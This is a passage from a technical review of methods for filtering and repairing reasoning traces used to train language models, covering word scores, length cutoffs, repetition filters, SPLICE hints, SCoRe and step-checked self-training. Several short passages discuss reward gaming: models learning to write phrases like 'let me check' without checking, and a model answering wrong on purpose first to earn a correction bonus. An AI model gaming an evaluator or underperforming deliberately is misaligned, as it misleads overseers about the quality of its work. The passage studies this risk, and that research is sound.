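|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 27.3% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 45.4% | 51.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 51.3% | 58.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9% | 27.1% | 31.2% | 34.8% |

The word score beat random choice for every student, by 2.1 to 5.9 points. Choosing the longest trace made three of the five students worse, so a preference for length doesn't fully explain the score's success. A preference for certain writers may still explain part of it, since each problem had traces from 11 writers.

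The last column uses a measure that Yang and colleagues proposed. It depends on the student as well as the text:

ratio = Σ min(rank of token, 100) / Σ −log(student's probability of token)

The ratio divides the sum of a trace's token ranks, capped at 100 each, by the sum of the tokens' negative log probabilities. A token's rank is its place in the student's list of next tokens, with the most likely token ranked 1. A token with rank 2 and probability 0.1 adds 2 to the numerator and 2.3 to the denominator, while one with rank 200 and probability 0.001 adds 100 and 6.9. Traces with a low ratio are therefore ones that the student would be unlikely to write but that still use tokens near the top of its list. Some of the measure's lead may come from tuning, because its average correlation with student accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.70 when the researchers capped ranks at 50 instead of 100. But it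 beat the word score for all five students, which suggests that a trace can suit one student and not another, a difference the word score misses because it is the same for every student.

The two 2026 studies also disagree about which teacher is better. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, students of gpt-oss-120b did worse than students of DeepSeek-R1 in all five cases. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 15.2% with gpt-oss-120b and 28.1% with DeepSeek-R1, whereas Li and colleagues got 50.5% and 29.5% on a different set of benchmarks. The amount of data is one likely reason. Yang and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar reasoning is harder for students to learn, and 5,000 traces may be too few to teach a new style that 500,000 can. If so, the best word filter for a small dataset may be the wrong one for a large one.

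### Length limits

LIMO rewards length, but developers often want to remove long traces because they cost more to train on and teach the model to write long answers. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, describe a way to set the limit from the data. Their method, for programming tasks, has a model write three traces per training problem and keeps the shortest one that is correct and doesn't loop. It then discards every remaining trace longer than

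cutoff = median length + α · MAD

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the lengths from their own median, and α is 1 by default.

Suppose nine traces have lengths of 400, 520, 600, 680, 700, 750, 900, 1,400 and 6,000 tokens. The median is 700. The sorted distances from it are 0, 20, 50, 100, 180, 200, 300, 700 and 5,300, so the MAD is 180 and the cutoff is 700 + 180 = 880. The rule discards the three longest traces. If the longest trace had been 16,000 tokens, the cutoff would still be 880, but the mean length would have risen from about 1,330 to 2,440.

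The default rule discards about a quarter of the data if trace lengths are symmetric around the median, because about half of all traces lie more than one MAD from it. It discards more when lengths have a long upper tail, as is common in reasoning traces.

After this training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote traces that were 34.6% shorter on average across four tasks, and its accuracy rose on all of them. The length rules contributed more to the shortening than to the accuracy gains. Fine-tuning on the model's own traces without selecting for length shortened traces by 17.8% on average and raised accuracy on APPS from 30.8% to 36.6%, compared with 37.5% for the full method.

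Longer traces are wrong more often, partly because harder problems lead to both longer traces and more errors. Huang and colleagues removed the effect of difficulty by sampling 10,000 responses to a single programming problem. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the median reasoning length was 9,489 tokens for failed attempts and 8,296 for successful ones. On a second, easier problem, failed attempts averaged 2,037 tokens and successful ones 850. Two problems are a small sample, but they suggest that length is somewhat predictive of correctness even when the problem stays the same.

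How well a fixed word limit filters traces depends on where it is set. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) generated 100 traces with Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems and tried several word limits. They measured the accuracy of the remaining traces but did not train a model on them.

| Word limit | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: dropped | AIME 2025: accuracy | AIME 2025: dropped |
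|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 16,000 | 76.4% | 13.0% | 66.2% | 13.4% |
| 12,000 | 80.6% | 29.9% | 71.7% | 38.7% |
| 10,000 | 82.9% | 38.6% | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| 8,000 | 71.9% | 49.9% | 54.4% | 61.5% |

Moderate limits raised accuracy, but the most severe one lowered it below where it started. The best limit differed between two years of the same competition, so a developer can't assume that a limit that works best on one dataset will suit another.

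The fall in accuracy at 8,000 words looks too steep for accuracy to be simply the share of remaining traces that are correct. On AIME 2024, tightening the limit from 10,000 to 8,000 words removes 11.3% of all traces. If accuracy were that simple share, correct traces would fall from 50.9% of the original pool (0.829 × 0.614) to 36.0% (0.719 × 0.501), a loss of 14.9 points, which is more than the limit removed in total. The figures would make sense if each problem has equal weight and counts as a failure once the limit has removed all its traces. On that reading, the 8,000-word limit lowers accuracy because it removes every trace for the hardest problems.

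The same loss would matter in a training set, and Li and colleagues' results are consistent with it. When they removed the longest 20% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, average accuracy fell by 2.9 points for Qwen3-8B and by 5.1 for Qwen2.5-7B (6.5 with longer outputs allowed). All of those traces had right answers, so the limit couldn't help by removing wrong ones, and it probably removed many solutions to hard problems. A length limit is therefore more useful where there is no answer check. SEER avoids part of the damage by first choosing the shortest right trace for each problem, which saves tokens without losing the problem.

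### Repetition and filler

Repetition filters detect loops, in which a reasoning model writes the same passage over and over until it runs out of space. SEER counts a trace as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appears at least 20 times. By this test, 2,848 of 3,298 truncated outputs (86.4%) from a range of open models were loops. The researchers checked the rest by hand and found some loops that the rule had missed.

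Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *JT-DA*, a report on a China Mobile model for analysing tables, give a stricter version along with a limit on filler words. For a trace r,

reject r if dup(r) > 20

reject r if L(r) / T(r) > 0.5

Here dup(r) counts repeats of 10-token sequences, T(r) is the total number of tokens, and L(r) is the number on a fixed list of low-information words. The list contains common function words, vague modifiers and contrastive conjunctions.

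The repetition rule is easy to defend, but it adds less to an answer check than the 86.4% might suggest. A trace that loops until it runs out of space usually has no final answer, so the answer check rejects it anyway. The rule only makes a difference for traces that loop for a while, recover and answer correctly. It can also flag sound traces if the repeated sequences it looks for are short. For example, a sound trace that reads 25 rows of a table and introduces each with the same ten words would exceed JT-DA's limit, but might pass SEER's.

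The effect of the filler rule depends almost entirely on its word list. Function words such as "the" and "of" make up a large part of ordinary English, so a broad list could reject normal prose, while a narrow one would reject almost nothing at a threshold of one half. Counting contrastive conjunctions as filler is odd for a reasoning dataset, because models often use "but" and "however" to introduce corrections. Vague modifiers also overlap with the tentative words that LIMO rewards.

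Chi and colleagues combined these rules with a minimum answer length and a minimum judge score of 8.5 out of 10. They compared the finished model with other models, which tests the pipeline as a whole but doesn't show whether either text rule helped.

### When a model hesitates

All these counts ignore where in the trace a word appears, and position seems to matter. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had Qwen3-8B score each line of its own traces for how strongly that line retracted or redid earlier work. On AIME 2024, 93% to 96% of correct traces had at least one line that scored above a moderate threshold, as did nearly all wrong ones. Whether a trace backtracks at all is therefore a weak sign of whether its answer is correct.

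The timing of backtracks was more informative. The first one typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and about 3,000 in wrong ones. Backtracks made up 4% to 5% of the lines in the last twentieth of correct traces, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong traces also had more clusters of backtracks, averaging about 4.7 compared with 1.8 or 1.9. An early correction is often part of a sound solution, while repeated reversals near the end suggest that the model hasn't found a working approach. The word score can miss this difference, because a trace with five early doubts can get the same score as one with five late ones.

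The researchers used this pattern to decide when to stop a model's reasoning, so its value as a filter for training data is unknown. The pattern also offers another way to reconcile LIMO with the later study, since whether a tentative word is a good or bad sign could depend on where it appears.

### Scoring two short traces

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 30 are multiples of 2 or 3. The answer is 20. The two traces below are invented, and their steps are numbered.

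Trace A is hesitant and right:

1. Perhaps I can add the 15 multiples of 2 to the 10 multiples of 3, giving 25.
2. But a few numbers might be in both lists. Let me check.
3. The 5 multiples of 6 are in both.
4. Alternatively, I can count those only once, giving 20.
5. The answer is 20.

Trace B is confident and wrong:

1. There are 15 multiples of 2 up to 30.
2. There are 10 multiples of 3 up to 30.
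3. Since the question asks for numbers of either kind, we add the two counts and get 25.
4. Therefore the answer is 25.

Suppose someone edits trace B without changing its logic or its answer of 25. They begin step 1 with "Perhaps there are" and step 2 with "There might be", then add a new step after step 2 that reads "Let me check that, and verify it again."

The table shows each of LIMO's four parts divided by its highest value among the three traces, so that they can be combined on one scale. The word counts include only the six words in the table of weights.

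| | A: hesitant, right | B: confident, wrong | B edited: hesitant, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| "Check", "verify" per 100 words | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| "Perhaps", "might" per 100 words | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| "Therefore", "since" per 100 words | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| LIMO-style score out of 100 | 65 | 49 | 95 |
| Steps with a branching word | 40% | 0% | 20% |

LIMO's weights correctly rank A above B. Ranking by branching share reverses this order, so a developer who removed the trace with the most branching would discard the only right answer. Preferring short traces also favours B. All three traces pass JT-DA's repetition rule.

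The edit's ten extra words also raise the wrong trace's LIMO score from 49 to 95, well above the right trace's. Deleting "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" from trace A would defeat the branching filter just as easily, because it would bring the trace's share to zero and leave its reasoning intact.

An answer check would remove both versions of B, and both LIMO and the 2026 study required correct answers. The inversion matters where no such check exists and for lucky guesses. Lucky guesses pass the check, so only the text rule is left to separate sound reasoning from unsound.

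### Style as a way to raise the score

Counting phrases like "let me check" is a proxy for checking, and it works to the extent that models that write them then go on to check. The count is the same whether or not they do, so if training rewards the phrases, models could learn to write them without checking.

A self-training loop could unintentionally break the link between hedging words and careful reasoning, because a model can probably learn to open a step with "Perhaps" more easily than it can learn to notice that it has counted five numbers twice. That would be evaluator gaming. Penalties on the content of reasoning raise the same concern, which a later section covers.

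A link between the word score and trace quality may not hold once the model writing the traces adapts to the score. None of the studies above measured this. In LIMO's pipeline and in Yang and colleagues' test, the traces came from fixed models that had not been trained to raise the score.

Li and colleagues measured one part of the mechanism. A Qwen3-8B student of DeepSeek-R1 was 12% more likely to follow one proposal with another than a student of gpt-oss, and it sometimes returned to ideas it had already rejected. Students therefore pick up the habits these filters count, even harmful ones. To find out whether the score then stops being useful, researchers would have to train a model for several rounds on its own traces, selected by word score, and compare it with a model trained on the same number of randomly selected correct traces. They would also need to check whether the score keeps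 rising after accuracy on new problems stops improving.

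## SPLICE: repairing a reasoning trace while it is being written

Text rules only choose among traces that already exist. Repair can add new ones, but STaR's version requires a short final answer that it can show the model and use to check the result, and a proof has no such answer. In October, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) described SPLICE in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*. SPLICE repairs a trace during generation. A second model compares the trace with a reference solution, finds where the trace stopped being useful, and adds a hint there.

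### How SPLICE works

SPLICE assigns models to three roles. The demonstrator, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, writes the traces. The tutor, a role shared by three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, checks them and writes the hints. The tutor has a human-written reference solution, so it never has to solve the problem itself. The student, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, learns from the finished traces. It is a smaller model that hasn't been trained in long reasoning.

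1. The tutor splits the reference solution into an ordered list of substeps.
2. The demonstrator reasons about the problem and writes up a final solution.
3. The tutor judges the solution five times without seeing the reasoning behind it. If all five judgements are favourable, the trace enters the dataset.
4. Otherwise, the tutor marks each substep as correct, incorrect or missing in the solution. It also finds the last paragraph of the reasoning that did constructive work, such as proving a substep, setting a useful subgoal or catching an error.
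5. The program deletes everything after that paragraph. The tutor writes a hint about the first substep that isn't yet correct, and the demonstrator continues from there.

The loop ends when the tutor accepts a solution or the demonstrator has used up 15 calls of at most 16,000 tokens each.

Requiring five favourable judgements makes the scorer strict. If a judge wrongly accepts a flawed solution 20% of the time and its errors are independent, it will accept one five times in a row only 0.03% of the time. One model's errors on the same text are likely to be correlated, so the real rate is probably higher. The scorer will also reject some sound solutions. If the judge accepts a sound solution 90% of the time, again with independent errors, it will do so five times in a row only 59% of the time. In the other 41% of cases, the demonstrator gets a hint it didn't need.

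The check covers the write-up but not the trace, so flawed reasoning can enter the dataset if the demonstrator writes a sound solution at the end. Earlier mistakes can also survive the cut, because it comes after the last useful paragraph rather than before the first wrong one.

### Five levels of hint

Hints range from level 0 to level 4. In the invented examples below, the demonstrator has to prove that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n, and is stuck on showing that it is a multiple of 3.

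| Level | What the hint gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The next goal | Show that the expression is a multiple of 3. |
| 1 | The specific claim to establish | Show that n − 1, n or n + 1 is a multiple of 3. |
| 2 | A method | Factor the expression, then check each remainder n can leave when divided by 3. |
| 3 | An outline of the argument | Write it as (n − 1)n(n + 1), find a multiple of 3 and an even number among the factors, and combine them. |
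| 4 | The difficult step in full | If n leaves remainder 0, n is a multiple of 3. If it leaves 1, n − 1 is. If it leaves 2, n + 1 is. |

The level starts at 0 and changes before each hint. Let v be the number of correct substeps in the latest solution and V the highest number in any earlier one. Then

- if v > V (progress), new level = max(0, level − 1)
- if v ≤ V (a stall), new level = min(4, level + 1)

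Suppose successive solutions get 2, 2, 1, 2 and 5 substeps right. The hints that follow them are at levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and 2. The fourth solution is better than the third, but it only matches the previous best of 2, so it counts as a stall.

In early runs, the demonstrator often ignored the hints. It either stopped reasoning at once or began the next paragraph with a word like "Wait" and went back to its own idea. To prevent this, the tutor now rewrites each hint in the demonstrator's style. Each hint begins with a reminder that the reasoning isn't finished and a point to verify, usually followed by a few questions. For 200 tokens after the hint, the software also prevents the demonstrator from ending its reasoning or using words such as "but", "maybe" and "alternatively".

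STaR deletes its hints before training, but SPLICE leaves them in the trace as if they were the demonstrator's own thoughts, so the student learns to write hints as well as follow them. The tutor's instructions forbid any mention of the reference solution. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes similar rules for correcting AI agents' mistakes, with a separate verifier that checks whether a correction leaks hidden information.

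### Yield and results

Mahdavi and colleagues ran the loop on 2,500 competition problems and got accepted traces for 2,130. The demonstrator solved 768 without help and 1,362 with at least one hint. On the other 370, the demonstrator ignored or contradicted every hint until the budget ran out.

The researchers fine-tuned the same student on five datasets, then tested each version on 90 AIME problems, with eight attempts at each, and on 45 olympiad proof problems, with 32 attempts at each. Three language models graded the proofs from 0 to 7. The models' average grade had a correlation of 0.80 with human grades on 90 proofs. One of the three models gave full marks to some empty write-ups, so the researchers added a rule to correct for this.

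| Training data | Traces | AIME | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more, of 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited traces | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct unedited traces only | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| All SPLICE traces | 2,130 | 61.5% | 1.21 | 25 |
| SPLICE, damaged traces removed | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |
| SPLICE, excessive hinting also removed | 1,790 | 64.2% | 1.14 | 45 |

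The fourth row is the main version of SPLICE. It raised AIME accuracy by 3.9 points (95% interval 1.0 to 6.9) and the mean proof score by 0.17 (0.09 to 0.27) compared with unedited traces. It also beat using only correct traces by 4.6 points on AIME and 0.11 on proofs, though the proof difference could be due to chance (−0.01 to 0.23). The student was still poor at proofs, scoring below 1 on about two-thirds of its attempts.

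The proof scores also depend on how the researchers handled attempts that never finished. They cut these attempts off, at the start of a repetition if there was one, and made the student write up what it had. The main SPLICE student needed this in 43% of its attempts, compared with 12% for the student trained on unedited traces, and 24 of the SPLICE student's 41 best proofs came from such attempts. If every unfinished attempt had scored zero, the SPLICE student's mean would be about 0.64 and the other student's about 0.87. SPLICE therefore improved the mathematics in the student's attempts but made the student much worse at stopping.

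### The tutor's knowledge or the repair?

SPLICE's gain over unedited traces could come partly from discarding failed attempts, adding solutions to harder problems, or bringing in knowledge from a stronger model and a human solution. Discarding failures explains little by itself, since training on only correct traces raised the proof score by just 0.07 and didn't help on AIME. Most of the gain therefore depends on the hinted traces, but every hinted trace combines repair with extra knowledge, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

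The correct-only comparison is also weaker than ordinary rejection sampling, because the demonstrator had only one unaided attempt per problem, whereas ReST-EM used at least 32. Mahdavi and colleagues write that the correct-only dataset can't be enlarged because it already includes every problem the demonstrator solved unaided. With more attempts, though, the demonstrator would probably have solved some of the remaining problems, and SPLICE itself could make up to 15 calls on each one.

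Two further experiments would help, and the researchers note that they have run neither. One would use a weaker tutor. The other would leave the hints in the traces but exclude them from the training loss, so that the student doesn't learn to write them. Hints make up only about 4% of the training tokens but account for a fifth to a quarter of the initial loss, because the student assigns them such low probability.

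The student learned to write hints to itself and did so in 30.5% of its proof attempts, while students trained without hints never did. Attempts with these hints scored about half a point higher, mostly because the student tended to write them on problems of medium difficulty. Among attempts at the same problem, the advantage was only 0.16 points, so writing hints probably explains at most a small part of the gain.

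Two other methods remove some of the tutor's advantages. *InT* (2026) has a model compare its own failed trace with a reference solution and rewrite the first wrong step, so there is no stronger tutor. It discards any repair that contains the final answer. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses no tutor at all, and has a model make five new attempts to continue from its own failed traces. It compares the result with fine-tuning on an equal number of correct traces, a kind of control that SPLICE lacks.

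*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (November 2026) compared the continuations a model chose with and without the solution, at points where its reasoning had gone wrong. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, having the solution raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1%. It made no reliable difference for larger models, where the rate went from 73.7% to 74.3% at 4 billion parameters and from 80.5% to 79.3% at 8 billion. Choosing a continuation is a different task from writing a hint, but the result suggests that the tutor's strength may matter as well as its reference solution.

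Showing a model the solution can even do harm, because the model then writes with less hesitation. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average uncertainty per token fell by 43% when it could see the solution, and that students can learn this confidence. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that a teacher with the solution penalised words such as "but" and "maybe" even when they led the student to the right answer. SPLICE probably avoids much of this problem, since the demonstrator writes nearly all of the text and never sees the solution.

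It may also be possible to remove the harmful part of the knowledge. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a method that shows a teacher the answer without the problem. The teacher's predictions must then come from the answer alone, so the method subtracts those predictions from the training signal.

### When a teacher rewrites the whole answer

A teacher that rewrites entire answers contributes even more of its own knowledge. In *Reflect, Rewrite, Repeat*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models this way on 700 arithmetic problems. When a model answered wrongly, a stronger teacher listed the mistakes and rewrote the answer, repeating this if the new version was still wrong. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of original and corrected answers with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in a pair more likely relative to the worse one.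 Finally, they fine-tuned it on the corrected answers.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B were mixed. Using Amazon's Nova Premier as the teacher raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 83.1% to 88.3%, but lowered the share of AIME 2025 problems it solved within ten attempts from 20.0% to 16.7%. Using DeepSeek-R1 instead raised that share to 30.0%, but the model did not improve at joining the last letters of words, a task on which the model taught by Nova Premier had improved from 40.7% to 53.3%. The paper's abstract quotes the better teacher's result for each benchmark, so no single model achieved all the figures it reports.

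Wang and colleagues also read 164 examples by hand. In 23 of them, the first answer to pass the check was correct but relied on flawed reasoning. After further rounds of correction, this was true of only 8. Even a strong teacher's repairs can therefore pass the check with flawed reasoning.

### Damaged traces and what removing them changed

SPLICE recorded every cut and hint, so the researchers could look for damaged traces without consulting test scores. They found four defects among the 2,130 accepted traces.

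- In 98 traces, compression had damaged the text. When a trace grew beyond 50,000 tokens, the tutor rewrote it at about 80% of its length.
- In 18, reasoning had leaked into the final solution.
- In 238, the hints had reached the top level without any verified progress.
- In 10, the write-up answered a different problem.

Mahdavi and colleagues predicted that removing compressed and leaked traces would improve the student's best proofs, and that removing traces with excessive hinting would help the student finish.

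| | All SPLICE traces | 121 damaged traces removed | 219 more removed for excessive hinting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts scoring 4 or more that reached 6 | 19% | 33% | 36% |
| Attempts that finished unaided, of 1,440 | 843 | 820 | 927 |
| Unfinished attempts caught in a repetition | 87% | 80% | 70% |

Both predictions held. Removing the 121 damaged traces, less than 6% of the data, also raised AIME accuracy by 2.9 points. It lowered the mean proof score slightly, from 1.21 to 1.15, because the student made fewer partly successful attempts.

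The evidence for each filter is limited. The researchers report one training run per dataset, and they didn't test removing 121 traces at random. The 41 best proofs came from only six problems, compared with 25 from five problems before filtering, so a change on one or two problems could account for much of the difference.

### Signs of drift

SPLICE ran for one round, and the student was a different model from the demonstrator, so it can't show drift over several rounds. But it does show how far repair moves traces from what a model would normally write. SPLICE measured this with the demonstrator's base model, the version before its reasoning training.

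| Traces | Median negative log-probability per token | Equivalent token probability | Forks per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.25 | 78% | 1.0 |
| SPLICE, no hints needed | 0.29 | 75% | 2.4 |
| SPLICE, with hints | 0.38 | 68% | 9.9 |

A fork is a point where the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among seven or more equally likely ones. Hinted traces had ten times as many forks as unedited ones. Hints are probably not the only cause, because hinted traces also come from harder problems, and SPLICE traces without hints were already less probable than unedited ones.

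Students trained on more heavily hinted data also repeated themselves more at test time. The student trained on all SPLICE traces fell into repetition in about 36% of attempts. The share was 34% after the first filter and 25% after the second, which removed the most heavily hinted traces. But the student trained on only the correct unedited traces, which contained no hints, still repeated itself in 23% of attempts, compared with 6% for the student trained on all unedited traces. Hints may make repetition worse, but something else must also contribute. If a student that repeats itself wrote the next round's traces, a developer would need to remove the repetitions, or the next student could learn them too.

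### Why fine-tuning on stored corrections fails

SPLICE deletes most failed work, so the student sees few examples of a mistake followed by its correction. The opposite design keeps both the mistake and the correction, in the hope that the model will learn to correct itself. *LogicTrack* (2026), for example, describes training traces for logic problems that contain a rejected step, a return to the earlier position and the correct step.

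Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that fine-tuning on corrections taught self-correction poorly. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve MATH problems, then told it there might be an error and asked it to try again. One dataset, built like STaR's, kept cases where the model had corrected a wrong answer. Another, Pair-SFT, matched wrong answers with right ones. They also developed a reinforcement learning method, SCoRe.

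| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR-style corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with unchanged right answers added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns give shares of all problems. Pair-SFT helped mainly by stopping the model from changing right answers to wrong ones, and it barely increased the number of wrong answers the model fixed.

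Kumar and colleagues identified two causes. The first is distribution mismatch, which arises because the stored mistakes came from the model before training and the trained model makes different ones. During fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting the stored first attempts but worse at correcting its own. In programming, Pair-SFT raised a model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but its second attempts at new problems were 1.8 points less accurate than its first.

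The second cause is behaviour collapse, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then change it little or not at all. The fourth row of the table shows an extreme case, where the model never turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse.

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch, because the model practises on mistakes it has just made. It doesn't prevent collapse, since a model that gets the answer right and leaves it alone earns full reward. SCoRe therefore has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep the first attempt close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus:

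bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two attempts, 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer gets a bonus of 2, and changing a right answer to a wrong one gets a penalty of 2.

The model could game the bonus by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. With α at 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total of 3, while two right answers earn only 2. There is no sign of this gaming on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points.

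The improvement between attempts was 4.4 points with the full method, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. It was 0.2 when training didn't use the model's own fresh first attempts, so avoiding the mismatch mattered most.

SPLICE's student has a similar mismatch, because it learns to continue from text that the demonstrator wrote. Mahdavi and colleagues didn't test whether the student could recover from its own mistakes.

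### Repairs that the model itself finds likely

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether it matters who writes a repair. In its method, GASP, one model solves a problem correctly and then plays two roles. As the polluter, it rewrites a short passage of the solution to include a mistake. As the agent, it must continue from the altered text and reach the right answer. The polluter earns a reward when the agent fails, and the agent earns one when it succeeds.

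At first, the agent almost never recovers. If it succeeds once in 1,000 tries, a group of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a success, and a group with only failures gives GRPO no training signal. GASP therefore also trains the agent to imitate short repairs, which the model writes itself after seeing both the original and altered passages. In a variant called GASP-T, GPT-5 writes the repairs from the same information.

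The researchers tested recovery on GSM8K problems that each model could reliably solve, with mistakes that GPT-5 had inserted.

| Model | Before training | No repairs to imitate | GPT-5's repairs | Its own repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% |

On the full benchmark, including problems the models couldn't reliably solve, the scores were lower but the order was the same. Qwen3-8B scored 46.4% with GPT-5's repairs and 85.7% with its own.

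The explanation offered is that the model already finds its own repairs fairly likely. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain from one training step on a repair w after altered text s is roughly proportional to

π(w | s) · ‖∇ log π(w | s)‖²

where π(w | s) is the probability that the model gives to the repair, and the second factor is the squared size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the training example pushes on the model's parameters. If two repairs have gradients of the same size and one is ten times as likely, it produces ten times the gain. But the paper also states that unlikely repairs can cause larger gradients, which would offset some of this advantage, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

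GPT-5's repairs also caused more drift. They shifted the model's internal activations further on a fixed set of unrelated questions, and accuracy on those questions fell more.

Both writers saw the correct passage, so access to the solution doesn't explain the difference. The stronger writer was a disadvantage here, which weakens the assumption that SPLICE needs a tutor as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, GASP trains only on problems that the model can already solve, whereas SPLICE gives hints on problems where the demonstrator has just failed. The model may not know the missing step in those problems, in which case the tutor has to supply it.

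SPLICE restyles its hints to sound natural, but this works only partly, since the hints were still about six times less probable under the untrained student than the demonstrator's own text. Having the demonstrator write its own hints from the reference solution, much as *InT* does, would test whether more natural hints lead to less repetition.

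## Checking the answer or checking the steps over five training rounds

The STaR experiments did not settle how much lucky guesses harm the trained model. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) blames them for stalls in self-training. On this account, the model copies their faulty steps and produces more of them in its next traces, so errors build up from round to round. Zhang's remedy, Verified Self-Improvement (VSI), keeps a trace with a correct answer only if its steps also pass automatic checks.

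### The four checks

VSI keeps a trace that passes all of these:

1. Answer: the final number matches the known answer.
2. Arithmetic: a program finds calculations written in the form "A + B = C", or the same with another operation, and recomputes them with SymPy. At least 80% must be right.
3. Consistency: the program records statements such as "total = 100". It rejects the trace if the value attached to a name changes by more than half between two mentions more than two steps apart.
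4. Constraints: counts of people or objects can't be negative or fractional, and parts must add up to the whole where the program can identify them.

Zhang set the arithmetic threshold below 100% to allow for misread equations, but this also lets real errors through. A trace with one wrong equation out of five scores 80% and passes, while a trace with one wrong out of four scores 75% and fails. If fewer than 500 traces pass all the checks in a round, the program lowers the threshold to 50%. A trace with no readable equations passes the arithmetic check automatically.

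### Results on school mathematics

Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, on the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. The model wrote eight solutions per problem in each round, or 59,784 per round. Zhang then fine-tuned the latest model on the accepted traces, whereas STaR restarts from the original model each round. The table shows how many traces each filter accepted in round one, and accuracy on the GSM8K test set.

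| Filter | Accepted | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, one random trace per problem | 7,473 | 80.5% | 82.1% | 81.2% | 78.1% | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| Right answer | 46,836 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Most common answer | 47,561 | 80.5% | 84.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 85.7% | 85.1% |
| Right answer and step checks | 30,983 | 80.5% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% | 91.0% |

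The step checks rejected 15,853 of the traces with right answers, or about 34%. The model trained on the rest was still improving in round five, when it scored 5.2 points higher than the answer-only model, a difference of about 69 test questions.

The gains carried over to harder problems. On MATH-500, which supplied no training data, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with step checks. With the answer check it peaked at 47.2% and ended at 46.2%, and with no filter it fell to 41.4%. The unfiltered model's solutions also became less varied. Zhang measured the overlap in wording between solutions to the same problem on a scale from 0 to 1. Between rounds one and five, it rose from 0.32 to 0.64 with no filter, but only from 0.30 to 0.35 with step checks.

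### Do lucky guesses cause the drift?

The answer-only model reached a plateau. Its score fell from 86.6% to 85.8%, a difference of about 11 questions out of 1,319, and Zhang notes that scores for the same model vary by one or two points between evaluation runs. Only the unfiltered model clearly got worse.

At the round-one rates, about 22% of the traces in the unfiltered set had wrong answers, and another 27% were lucky guesses, which had right answers but failed a step check. The answer-only set had no wrong answers, but 34% of its traces were lucky guesses. The model trained on it gained five points and roughly held them, but it should have declined too if lucky guesses were enough to make errors build up. Wrong answers are therefore a likelier cause of the collapse, though lucky guesses could still explain the plateau.

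Majority voting weakens the case a little further. In round one, the filter that kept the most common answer accepted 725 more traces than there were right answers, so at least 725 of the accepted traces were wrong. It still finished within a point of the answer check on GSM8K and beat it on MATH-500, scoring 48.0%. A later section covers majority voting as a training reward.

The step-checked set was also a third smaller than the answer-only set. With 16 traces per update, the model was updated about 1,900 times on it in round one, compared with 2,900 times on the answer-only set. Fewer updates may mean less drift, whatever the traces contain. Training on 30,983 randomly chosen traces with right answers would have tested this, but Zhang's experiment didn't include that control.

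It is also unclear how many of the rejected traces were lucky guesses. Reasoning models often notice and correct their own mistakes, but the arithmetic check still counts the original wrong equation, so it can reject a sound trace. The consistency check can flag a trace that uses "total" for two different quantities.

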